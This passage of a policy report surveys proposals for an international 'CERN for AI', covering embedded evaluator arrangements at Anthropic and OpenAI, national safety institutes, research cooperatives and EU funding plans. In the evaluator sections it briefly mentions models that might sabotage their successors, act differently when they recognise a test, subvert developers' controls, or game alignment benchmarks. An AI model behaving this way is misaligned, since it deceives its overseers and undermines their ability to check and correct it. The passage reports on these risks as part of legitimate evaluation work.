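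This optimism rests partly on CERN's legal status. As an intergovernmental organisation, CERN has privileges and immunities, which generally protect such bodies from national courts, and its member governments fund it directly. Chatham House argued that this insulates CERN from political pressure in a way even a national laboratory cannot match. Each member state also has one vote on CERN's Council, which makes it harder for one government or industry to take control. An AI laboratory with the same status could publish a finding that embarrassed a powerful company with less fear of a lawsuit or a sudden loss of funds. The AI Safety Project would probably lack most of this protection if its founders chose not to make it intergovernmental.

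Immunity does not give a laboratory a right of access, however. Chatham House recognised that researchers would depend on companies choosing to share information unless the law required them to, as safety rules do in aerospace. Companies had already promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House thought it unclear how much such promises would mean without regulation. A laboratory that was always behind the companies might also struggle to recruit good researchers.

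Some of Chatham House's other doubts apply to any large scientific project. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade, and such projects often run late and over budget. An AI laboratory could grow faster because it can add chips and servers in stages. More seriously, researchers testing a model by itself would miss some harms that appear only when people use it for a particular purpose. Chatham House considered the idea credible but warned that the laboratory might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

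### What companies allowed in 2026

By 2026 several companies were giving outsiders much deeper access than these doubts would suggest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, describes a pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A small non-profit had therefore done part of the brokering that Chatham House envisaged for an international body.

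Evaluators then sought to work inside the companies. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before its release is not enough. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before then, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Access through an API, or to older models, is therefore a weaker remedy than it seemed in 2023.

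In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms of publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

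METR takes no fee from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The arrangement largely addresses both worries that Ho and colleagues raised, because METR gets deep access and its researchers work beside Anthropic's developers without taking jobs there.

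Publication has been more difficult. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

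The chair of the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can learn what METR concluded and that much of the evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

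A shared laboratory would not necessarily do better. If it got access by contract, Anthropic would have the same reason to insist on redactions, and a stronger one if some member states had their own AI companies. But member governments could pass laws entitling the laboratory to show the evidence in confidence to a committee of officials, which METR cannot offer.

OpenAI has granted narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire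 will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week project. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can examine selected alignment tests. It says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more. OpenAI can also request redactions, though Transluce may report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

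Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo Research argues that outsiders most need to examine models before release. If so, this rule withholds some of the most useful findings from the public. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so there will be some oversight but no public check. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

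In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the pilot met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found this claim plausible, which suggests that the Accord requires less than Altman had promised.

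Anthropic's arrangement with METR also has critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, which METR has disclosed. More money and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could help with both problems. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which is harder to fix. A company that withdrew access would be embarrassed, but it might prefer that to a damaging report.

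Embedded evaluators also do different work from a research laboratory. They mostly check what a company says about its models, and their methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) pointed out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra worried that talk of auditing was premature and wanted the evidence about risk made public. The lack of settled methods also supports the case for a public laboratory, which could spend years developing methods for evaluators in every company to use. This is probably the best remaining argument for such a laboratory, now that companies have shown they will let some outsiders in.

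### How it differs from national institutes

Several governments already run smaller bodies with a similar purpose. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the November 2023 summit, and Japan and Canada followed. The American and British institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards against misuse. Like the staff of a safety research laboratory, these public researchers tested a private company's model without building a rival to it.

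The institutes have relied on companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. White's letter of December 2026 says that Anthropic still works with the British institute on the safety and security of its models. National institutes have an advantage over an international laboratory in some kinds of testing, because a government will more readily share secret knowledge about weapons or hacking with its own officials than with staff from many countries.

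A national institute has to follow its government's priorities. In 2025 Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An international laboratory with a treaty and several funders would be harder for one government to redirect. Chatham House saw this protection in CERN's legal status.

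The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 to share findings and develop common approaches to testing. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. They did not create a shared laboratory with its own staff, so a country with little computing power gained colleagues to consult but no large cluster for experiments. Members could add a common budget and a shared computing centre more quickly than they could negotiate a new treaty organisation. These additions would supply much of what the AI Safety Project was meant to provide, but they would not give researchers a right to examine companies' models. The United States is the government best placed to grant that right for most of the leading Western models.

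## The case for a general research cooperative open to scientists

A general research cooperative would have its own chips and train its own research models, so it would not depend on companies for access to models. Its supporters mostly worry about who gets to do AI research and who benefits from it. They want governments to share the cost of equipment that no university can buy, open it to scientists in many fields, and publish the results.

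### Money, topics and shared results

Universities cannot pay for research at the frontier. America's National Science Foundation (NSF) helped to set up 18 national AI research institutes in 2020 and 2021, each of which could receive up to $4 million a year for five years (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Stanford University white paper, May 2022). The maximum grant, $20 million, would cover about 4 per cent of a leading training run in 2025, if such a run cost $500 million, as Abecassis and colleagues estimated.

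European scientists have the same problem. Advisers to the European Commission said in 2024 that a few companies, largely in the United States and China, own most AI infrastructure and that "even public research labs depend on them for computing power", according to Times Higher Education's *Create European institute for AI research, Brussels told*. Gruppo 2003, an association of Italian scientists, still described a gap of orders of magnitude between public and private computing in *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026).

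The shortage affects some scientists much more than others. A chemist who wants a model to write code or summarise papers can buy access to a very good one cheaply. Researchers who want to train a model in a new way, or study how its abilities develop during training, need chips and full access to the model. Ho and colleagues noted that companies' limits on access could prevent some socially valuable uses. A scientist who relies on a commercial model may also be unable to repeat an experiment once the company changes or withdraws the model.

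Supporters also argue that companies choose research topics by expected profit. A company has little reason to build a model for a language whose speakers have little money, or to spend ten years on a theory of why its methods work. In a 2025 manifesto written with colleagues, the Italian physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and the mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci compare the missing theory to thermodynamics, which explained the steam engine and helped engineers improve it.

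However, companies do fund some research of great public value. AlphaFold, probably the best-known scientific use of AI, came from Google DeepMind. So the argument that companies follow profit is stronger for neglected topics than for science in general, and a cooperative that worked on already popular topics would lose much of its justification.

The third argument is that shared results benefit many countries at once. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of research by nine countries and the European Union from 2010 to 2019, which found that papers with authors from several countries were more likely to be highly cited, and those with authors from four or more countries were the most likely. This is weak evidence that collaboration improves research, since strong researchers find foreign partners more easily and a paper with more authors has more people to publicise it.

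CERN is a more persuasive example. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there to help physicists share information, and people everywhere could then use it. In September 2025 he called for a non-profit body like CERN to promote international AI research, so that a few companies would not control AI as they had come to control personal data (Prima Pagina News, *L'appello di Berners-Lee*, 2025).

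These arguments suggest that a cooperative should do more than hand out computing time. If it divided 100,000 chips equally among 10,000 scientists, each would get ten, which is useful but far too few to train a frontier model. If it used most of them to train one large model and published the weights, data and code, every scientist could study the same expensive model, much as physicists share the data from one collider. The case for a cooperative is strongest when it does this. But scientists would have to agree on which model to train, and those with other ideas would wait longer to use the chips.

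### Marcus's mission and Stanford's institute

Marcus had made the first two arguments in 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems in AI, while companies preferred narrow problems with a quick return, such as placing advertisements. In a newspaper article that July, he proposed an international mission to teach machines to read a text and understand it well enough to reason about it. The results would be a public good. He did not settle who would pay or how members would divide the computing power. This mattered less at the time because he and Russell did not expect the equipment to cost very much.

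Companies have since spent enormous sums on models that can read long documents and answer hard questions about them. Marcus was too pessimistic about what companies would attempt, though he still disputes how well their models understand anything. His other concern has held up better, since a handful of companies own the most capable models.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a much smaller institution, with a more definite plan for starting it. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the American government, had recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute, or MAIRI. Zhang and colleagues' Stanford white paper worked out how to set it up. MAIRI would occupy a building at an established American university, so it could start work without first constructing a campus. Its staff would do basic and applied research and study how governments should manage AI. It would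 also run workshops, fellowships and short visits for outsiders.

The United States would pay the initial costs, and "like-minded" governments would join it in funding and governing the institute. Zhang and colleagues compared three legal forms, mainly by how quickly each could start and how well it could attract money:

- A cooperative agreement with the NSF would be the most flexible form and fairly quick to set up, but such agreements usually bring in small sums.
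- A federally funded research centre, like the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford, could get large and steady funding. It would take longer to set up, and its main client would always be the American government.
- A joint endowment might start soonest, would need little administration and could support itself from interest. But the American government would have little control over its timetable, and the US-Israel science foundation, which works this way, has had no increase in its endowment since 1984 and struggles to keep up with the cost of research.

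The blueprint for MAIRI recommends starting with a cooperative agreement and perhaps turning the institute into a federal research centre later. Researchers from member countries would use commercial cloud services at first, while the institute raised money for its own secure computing centre. Much of the work would be unclassified, so foreign scientists could take part without American security clearances, but the blueprint does not promise to publish everything. Members would agree in advance on rules for sharing data and handling intellectual property, instead of renegotiating them for every project.

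MAIRI would be easier to set up than a treaty organisation, but less independent. The white paper says that the institute would reinforce American leadership in AI, and the NSF would review its performance every year. Its partners would have to trust that a future American government would not redirect or close it. Zhang and colleagues also said that a project on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider was beyond what they envisaged. MAIRI would help researchers work together, but it would do much less to close the gap in computing power.

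### LAION's open supercomputer

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data sets for training AI, wanted to close that gap. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A week later, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, instead asked governments to create an international organisation like CERN that would continue large-scale research, but in public.

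LAION addressed its request to the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023). The proposed organisation would have a publicly funded supercomputer with 100,000 of the latest AI chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $3 billion. The supercomputer would train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other people can adapt to their own tasks. LAION would make these models open source, so a university or small business could benefit without getting any time on the supercomputer.

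The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* reported that the organisers told governments they had to act quickly to free universities and public bodies from the "technological monopoly" of companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* describes two kinds of democratisation in the plan: democratic oversight of how the models are built, and free access to them afterwards. These could conflict, because once the organisation had published a model, voters and their governments would have little say over what anyone did with it.

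The petition gathered 3,627 signatures, but according to openPetition the organisers never submitted it. It is still the clearest version of the plan to train a model once and share it with everyone. It is also the most likely to produce a model near the frontier, so the risk of misuse is a more serious objection to it than to a workshop programme or a modest computing grant.

### One site or many: EDIRAS and CAIRNE

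European supporters have argued most about whether to put the laboratory in one place. On 15 April 2024 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) to help scientists in every field use AI. The institute would spread its facilities across the continent and provide cloud services, training, good data and very large amounts of computing power.

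EDIRAS would be open to publicly funded researchers, Research Professional News reported. A separate European AI in Science Council would fund them to adopt AI in their own disciplines, according to Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*. The users would mostly be academics, who normally publish their results, but the advisers also wanted partnerships with companies to make private data available for research, and that data might come with restrictions.

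The advisers gave no cost estimate. Their chair, Nicole Grobert, said that was for the Commission to decide, though she wanted it to be bold. *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (Science|Business, 2024) cites a Commission source who said the most likely course was a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, followed by expansion from 2028. The Commission later started a pilot of a "virtual institute" called RAISE.

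Grobert argued that a distributed institute would include all parts of Europe, and that a single site was outdated now that people work from home. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, thought that expanding existing supercomputing centres would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch. He pointed out that most CERN scientists already work elsewhere. The Commission source also doubted that member states would agree on one location for something as sensitive as AI.

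Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Aachen and a founder of CLAIRE, welcomed the advisers' interest but criticised their design. He feared that the Commission could create a distributed institute simply by renaming existing programmes. He said a major effort needed "a visible focal point", with supercomputers dedicated to AI. He also thought the advisers had concentrated too much on AI for science and neglected uses in engineering, manufacturing and public administration. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki similarly complained that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on science and academia.

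CLAIRE now calls itself CAIRNE. Early in 2026 its chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, accused the Commission of "playing with words" by applying CERN's name to initiatives that did not resemble CERN. They listed six attributes that CAIRNE believes made CERN succeed:

1. An international treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. CERN takes only public money, and no company, single country or outside organisation, such as the Commission, controls it.
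3. Each member state appoints both a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
4. Funding is substantial, stable and long-term.
5. People, money and equipment come together in one place.
6. Scientists from all over Europe visit for a time and then take what they have learned home.

Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries to found a laboratory on this pattern. Governments would fund it entirely, and visiting researchers from the member countries would share the equipment with the permanent staff. The six attributes do not include open publication, although CERN's treaty requires it and countries outside the coalition would benefit mainly from it.

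The list describes CERN reasonably well but overstates how secure its funding is under the treaty. CERN's Council approves the budget each year, and members may leave. The list also doesn't prove what caused CERN's success. The fusion project ITER also has a treaty, government funding and a single large site, but it is more than a decade behind its original schedule. A better test would compare several international laboratories, including disappointing ones.

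A treaty can also create a laboratory with several sites. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation, has sites in several countries. In June 2025, Europe's intergovernmental research organisations offered their expertise and ways of governing themselves as a foundation for a shared European plan for AI, according to EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025). Member states could give an AI laboratory CERN's independence and stable budget while dividing its computers among several places. This would address Hoos's worry about rebranding and avoid a fight over the location, but it would not satisfy the wish for a focal point.

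### Where the €100 billion came from

Press reports about a European CERN for AI often give a price of €100 billion. The figure comes from *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal dated 7 November 2023 by CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of robotics companies and researchers. Six days later, AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI moonshot proposal* (2023) reported that the plan called for about €100 billion over six years from EU member states and associated countries. Science|Business repeated the figure in April 2024 in its article about EDIRAS, which had no budget of its own.

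The public money would pay for the whole initiative, not only the "CERN for AI", which would be the hub of a large network of AI centres. The proposal's full title refers to trustworthy generative AI for "safe physical interaction with the real world", so it covered robots as well as research models. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the cost of building the Large Hadron Collider at $4.75 billion, about a twentieth of the initiative's price.

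The economist Wim Naudé called the request a "lifeline" from taxpayers to a mediocre industry and described the two organisations as lobbyists. That is harsh on CLAIRE, which began as a campaign by researchers, but the moonshot was meant to make European AI competitive by 2029, which goes well beyond giving scientists better tools. A programme with that aim would be under pressure to support European companies, and those companies might not want it to share its best results with the rest of the world.

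### Parisi's centre

On 29 August 2026 the local news site Bergamonews reported that a Nobel laureate had called for a European CERN for AI. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026) identifies him as Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize. The article gave no timetable or budget, and the proposal was already almost a year old.

Parisi, Contucci and their colleagues opened a petition on 3 October 2025 and presented their plan at a round table in Bologna six days later. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact institution with a physical hub, a small permanent staff, medium-term fellowships and a rotating group of visitors. It would begin with computers that Europe already has and add its own in stages. Small teams would look for efficient models that need less data and computing power, instead of trying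 to outspend American companies. This is a sensible plan for a laboratory with limited money, but nobody knows whether efficient methods would let small teams catch up with large companies, which can use the same methods on far more chips.

The centre would guarantee its scientists the freedom to publish and would prefer open-source software. A partner foundation would work with industry and support new companies. Contucci and colleagues think that a "diversified funding base" would protect the centre's independence, whereas CAIRNE wants to protect independence by accepting only public money. Having many funders helps a laboratory survive the loss of one, while taking only public money avoids pressure from private funders.

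The manifesto's first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks but disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. A public research centre can attract people on both sides of that argument because it does not require them to agree on a pause or a monopoly. The manifesto does not specify which countries would belong or what each would pay. In *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?*, the journalist Luca Tremolada asked who would fund the centre and who would give up some control over their own research. He noted that earlier attempts had produced no headquarters, common budget or unified management.

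The Italian government has given the idea some support. At a debate in February 2026 at Italy's national academy, the Accademia dei Lincei, the research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, promised to promote a coordinated research programme in Brussels. The academy's leaders wanted a public centre with open databases and code. Parisi told the meeting that AI research had moved dramatically from public institutions to companies, and that this had reduced democratic oversight. In November he was still calling for a European pool of scientists and for states to manage AI, according to Zazoom's *Il Nobel Parisi* (2026).

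### Countries without laboratories

All the European plans would mainly help researchers in countries that already have good universities. Ho and colleagues considered a way to reach everyone else, a Frontier AI Collaborative in which governments, companies and charities would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of poorer countries and sometimes promises in advance to buy a vaccine if a company develops it. The Collaborative could make similar deals for a medical AI model that works in a neglected language.

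Member states and development programmes would fund the Collaborative. AI companies would supply much of the technology, and local businesses and charities would help adapt it. The Collaborative would control who could use its models and would not necessarily publish the weights. For this, Ho and colleagues drew on a different precedent, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which gives countries a supply of sensitive material under international control.

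They also described a more ambitious role for the Collaborative. It could offer its models to countries that agreed to regulate AI strictly or restrict its military use. It could also warn experts early about threats that other AI systems might soon pose, and use its models to repair security flaws in power grids and other essential systems. This work would require very capable models, so the Collaborative would begin to resemble a joint frontier laboratory.

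Ho and colleagues had serious doubts about both purposes. A clinic with unreliable electricity and no trained staff gains little from free access to a model. Access would have to come with investment in schools, infrastructure and local companies, which costs so much that other development projects might do more good for the same money. The Collaborative might also spread dangerous technology, since a general-purpose model strong enough to defend against cyberattacks could probably help carry them out. Ho and colleagues thought it might have to exclude some states. They did not settle whether it could be powerful enough to matter and still control its technology.

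Switzerland has tried a more modest way of sharing AI. Its foreign ministry and the country's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at Davos in January 2024. The partners included the Swiss and Finnish national computing centres, the European research network ELLIS and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects African researchers. ICAIN matches researchers who lack computing power with institutions that have it, so they can work together on problems such as those in the UN's development goals.

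The Swiss computing centre's Alps machine has more than 10,000 advanced chips, but it serves Swiss science generally, so this number is a poor measure of ICAIN's size. The network has no large machine of its own and depends on what its partners are willing to lend. That allowed it to start without a treaty or a construction site, but it also makes ICAIN more like a scientific exchange programme than like CERN. Its partners could withdraw their help much more easily than a CERN member could stop paying.

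### What supporters say about safety

Supporters of a cooperative tend to make safety one research topic among others. MAIRI's staff, for example, would have studied the risks of AI as well as its uses. Contucci and colleagues go further and put safety and ethics at the core of their centre, which would investigate how to build AI that does not harm people even when a user tells it to. But it would also work on systems that reason and improve themselves, robotics, medicine and saving energy. When the budget was tight, safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for chips, which would not happen in a laboratory devoted to safety.

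LAION made the bolder argument that openness itself makes AI safer. Its open letter about the EU's planned AI law, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), called this "safety through transparency." When a developer publishes a model, thousands of independent researchers can look for faults in it without signing a contract with the company. Nobody can limit what they study or publish, whereas the evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 had to accept such limits.

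The argument works best for faults that a developer can correct before the model does much harm. Publication also gives the model to people who want to misuse it, and nobody can recall the copies. LAION seems to have accepted that some systems need more than transparency. In its *Open letter to EU Parliament*, it wanted the highest-risk systems to be tested in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with strong security controls. Contucci and colleagues make a similar exception and would release software openly only "when it does not endanger the public". They do not explain who would decide that, or what evidence would be enough.

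## What the European Union has funded under the name, and what it costs

The European Union has made the main attempt so far to build a CERN for AI. Most of the money it hopes to raise would pay for data centres where companies and researchers could train large models. A much smaller sum would start a research laboratory. European leaders have justified both mainly by the need to keep up with the United States and China, and safety has been a secondary aim at most.

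This policy began in July 2024 with Ursula von der Leyen's programme for a second term as president of the European Commission. She wanted Europe to become "a global leader in AI innovation" and promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". *The EU's seat at the table* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) quotes the pledge at the front and takes it as support for a large central laboratory, but the pledge could also describe a council that only awards grants.

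Juijn and Pataki belonged to the Centre for Future Generations, which followed this report with its blueprint in January 2025. Both reports argue that trustworthy AI would be good for business. According to the Centre, European companies lag 40 to 70 per cent behind American ones in adopting AI, partly because they do not trust it. A hospital, for example, needs a diagnostic system it can rely on completely. The Centre cited a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations that trust AI are 26 per cent more likely to adopt it. If so, a European laboratory that made models more reliable would help both the economy and safety.

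The Deloitte figure is weak evidence, because organisations may come to trust AI by using it. If customers will pay for reliability, American companies already have a reason to supply it. Public money is needed most for faults that customers would not notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because fixing them may not increase sales.

Besides their market argument, Juijn and colleagues called the safety of frontier AI an unsolved scientific problem that Europe should not leave to foreign companies, and they doubted that regulation would be enough. They also wanted Europe to have its own AI for defence against cyberattacks. These are reasons to build frontier models in Europe, so their laboratory would be a joint frontier laboratory, though it would have economic aims that MAGIC did not.

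### How the blueprint would work

The laboratory's mission would be trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The Centre for Future Generations divided the work into four areas:

1. Basic research into interpretability and reliability.
2. Scaling up promising methods into cutting-edge systems.
3. Applications for urgent social problems.
4. Hardware for responsible AI development.

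Only the first area is mainly about safety, though its results are supposed to shape the systems built in the second. Unlike the MAGIC proposal, the blueprint does not require proof that the current system is safe before scaling.

The management model comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. An ARPA programme manager chooses a hard problem, pays outside teams to work on it for a few years, and can stop funding those that make no progress. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had recommended this model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. It suits a field where nobody knows which method will work, and Juijn and colleagues had already asked for several research approaches to be pursued at once.

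ARPA owns no large laboratory, however, and outside teams would be a poor place to keep models that spies want to steal. The Centre therefore added a second track of in-house researchers, who could work under tighter security and exchange ideas quickly. On the first track, programme directors could freely fund universities and companies. The arrangement is flexible, but the two tracks would compete for the same chips, so every outside project that got a large share would delay the in-house team's next big training run.

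A Member Representative Board would protect the institution's mission on behalf of the countries that paid for it. Two independent boards of experts would advise it and publish their views. The Mission Alignment board would check whether the research still served the laboratory's purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment board would deal with larger models and their release. The member countries would have the final say. They would find it embarrassing to ignore a public expert warning against a training run, but governments that had joined to catch up with America might do so anyway.

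Membership would come in tiers. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners in the EU's research programme such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later at a lower tier, without access to the most sensitive technology. This deals with the conflict between broad membership and tight security in a more orderly way than MAGIC does, although lower-tier members would still pay for work they could not see.

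Juijn and colleagues also wanted several levels of security, with research open where responsible and protected where necessary. The laboratory would decide case by case whether to publish a model's weights. Its researchers would work at a single site, while the chips could be in one to five other places. Separating the two makes sense, because scientists benefit from meeting each other and data centres need cheap land and a lot of electricity.

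The Centre recommended setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body the EU can create for research programmes under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is one. The Council, where the member governments meet, can create a Joint Undertaking by regulation, so national parliaments do not have to ratify a new treaty, which could save years. But the laboratory would depend on EU institutions, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be joining a body founded under a treaty they are not party to.

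### What €30–35 billion would buy

Juijn and colleagues estimated that computing infrastructure able to compete with the leading companies' would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year. A few months later, the blueprint gave the same figure as the cost of establishing the whole institution. If chips and data centres would use the full sum, as the first report implies, salaries, buildings and grants to outside teams would cost extra.

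The EU later planned seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission expects them to cost about €30 billion in total, or about €43,000 per chip, including the building and equipment. At that price, €30–35 billion would buy roughly 700,000 to 800,000 chips. A cluster of that size would have been enormous in 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI had just started using one with 100,000 chips. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had about 32,000 between them, most of an older generation.

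Some of the assumptions behind the estimate are out of date. The budget was meant to match the spending of the leading companies, which has since risen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a later commentary, reports that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5 times every year. At that rate, the successor to a model that cost €100 million in 2024 would cost about €1.2 billion in 2026 and over €4 billion in 2027. A fixed budget spread over three years would keep the project close to the leading companies at first, but it would be much further behind them by the end.

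The blueprint noted that Microsoft already planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, six or seven times the proposed laboratory's annual budget. It argued that money mattered less than before, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just produced a strong model with relatively few resources, and progress now came more from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer. It concluded that a newcomer with good ideas had a chance.

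DeepSeek showed that a company can follow the leaders cheaply, but not that it can overtake them. In 2026 investors still behaved as if money mattered. In November, Anthropic's share offering raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was about twice the Centre's three-year budget, and Anthropic also had revenue from customers.

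The German computer scientist Jakob Uszkoreit helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He wanted to build a European AI with his own team and said in June 2026 that it would take €50 billion, about 50% more than the Centre's figure, partly to pay for data centres that were available quickly, according to *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026). CLAIRE and euRobotics had asked for €100 billion in 2023, but their figure covered a network that included robotics and existing AI centres, so it is not directly comparable with his.

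All these figures are for a laboratory that competes at the frontier. A safety research laboratory could run on far less money. The Centre's estimate is best read as what a European frontier laboratory would have cost in 2024. It would probably cost at least twice as much today, and critics doubt that a late entrant would do much for safety even if it could afford to compete.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

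Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the EU's largest AI investment programme, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to BABL AI's *EU Commission, EIB Partner to Finance AI Gigafactories Across Europe*, one goal was to raise up to €20 billion for as many as five "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training AI. The EU already had a network of smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations considered these useful for start-ups and universities but too small and scattered for frontier models.

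The programme grew before bidding opened. In December 2025 the Commission signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to help interested groups of companies turn their ideas into projects that a bank would finance. The Austrian research portal era.gv.at (2025) reported that formal bidding would open in early 2026, but it opened on 30 July. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the Commission by then wanted up to seven sites for about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors.

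Much of this money has not been committed. Stan found that only about €1 billion had been. On the same day, ntv's *EU-Kommission startet Milliardenprojekt für KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reported that just under €10 billion in public funding was available. The larger figure matches the planned public share, so it probably includes money that governments have not yet firmly promised. Neither figure includes the €20 billion that has to come from investors, who will want a return.

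Each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre running in the EU, and together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power. The Commission wants them to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The average site would cost a little over €4 billion. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading cluster would cost more than $20 billion in 2028, so a European gigafactory might open with about a quarter of that budget. The seven together would cost more than that one cluster, but their owners could not easily train a single model across sites in different countries.

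The €30 billion is also the lower end of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for the laboratory it proposed. The Commission has in effect accepted that cost without setting up the institution. CERN owns its accelerators, and its members decide together which experiments to run on them. A gigafactory has private investors to repay and rents its chips to whoever needs them, so its owners have no reason to favour safety research over a company training a chatbot. The Commission calls the sites "sovereign", but the chips will still come from America.

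### A competition for one large model

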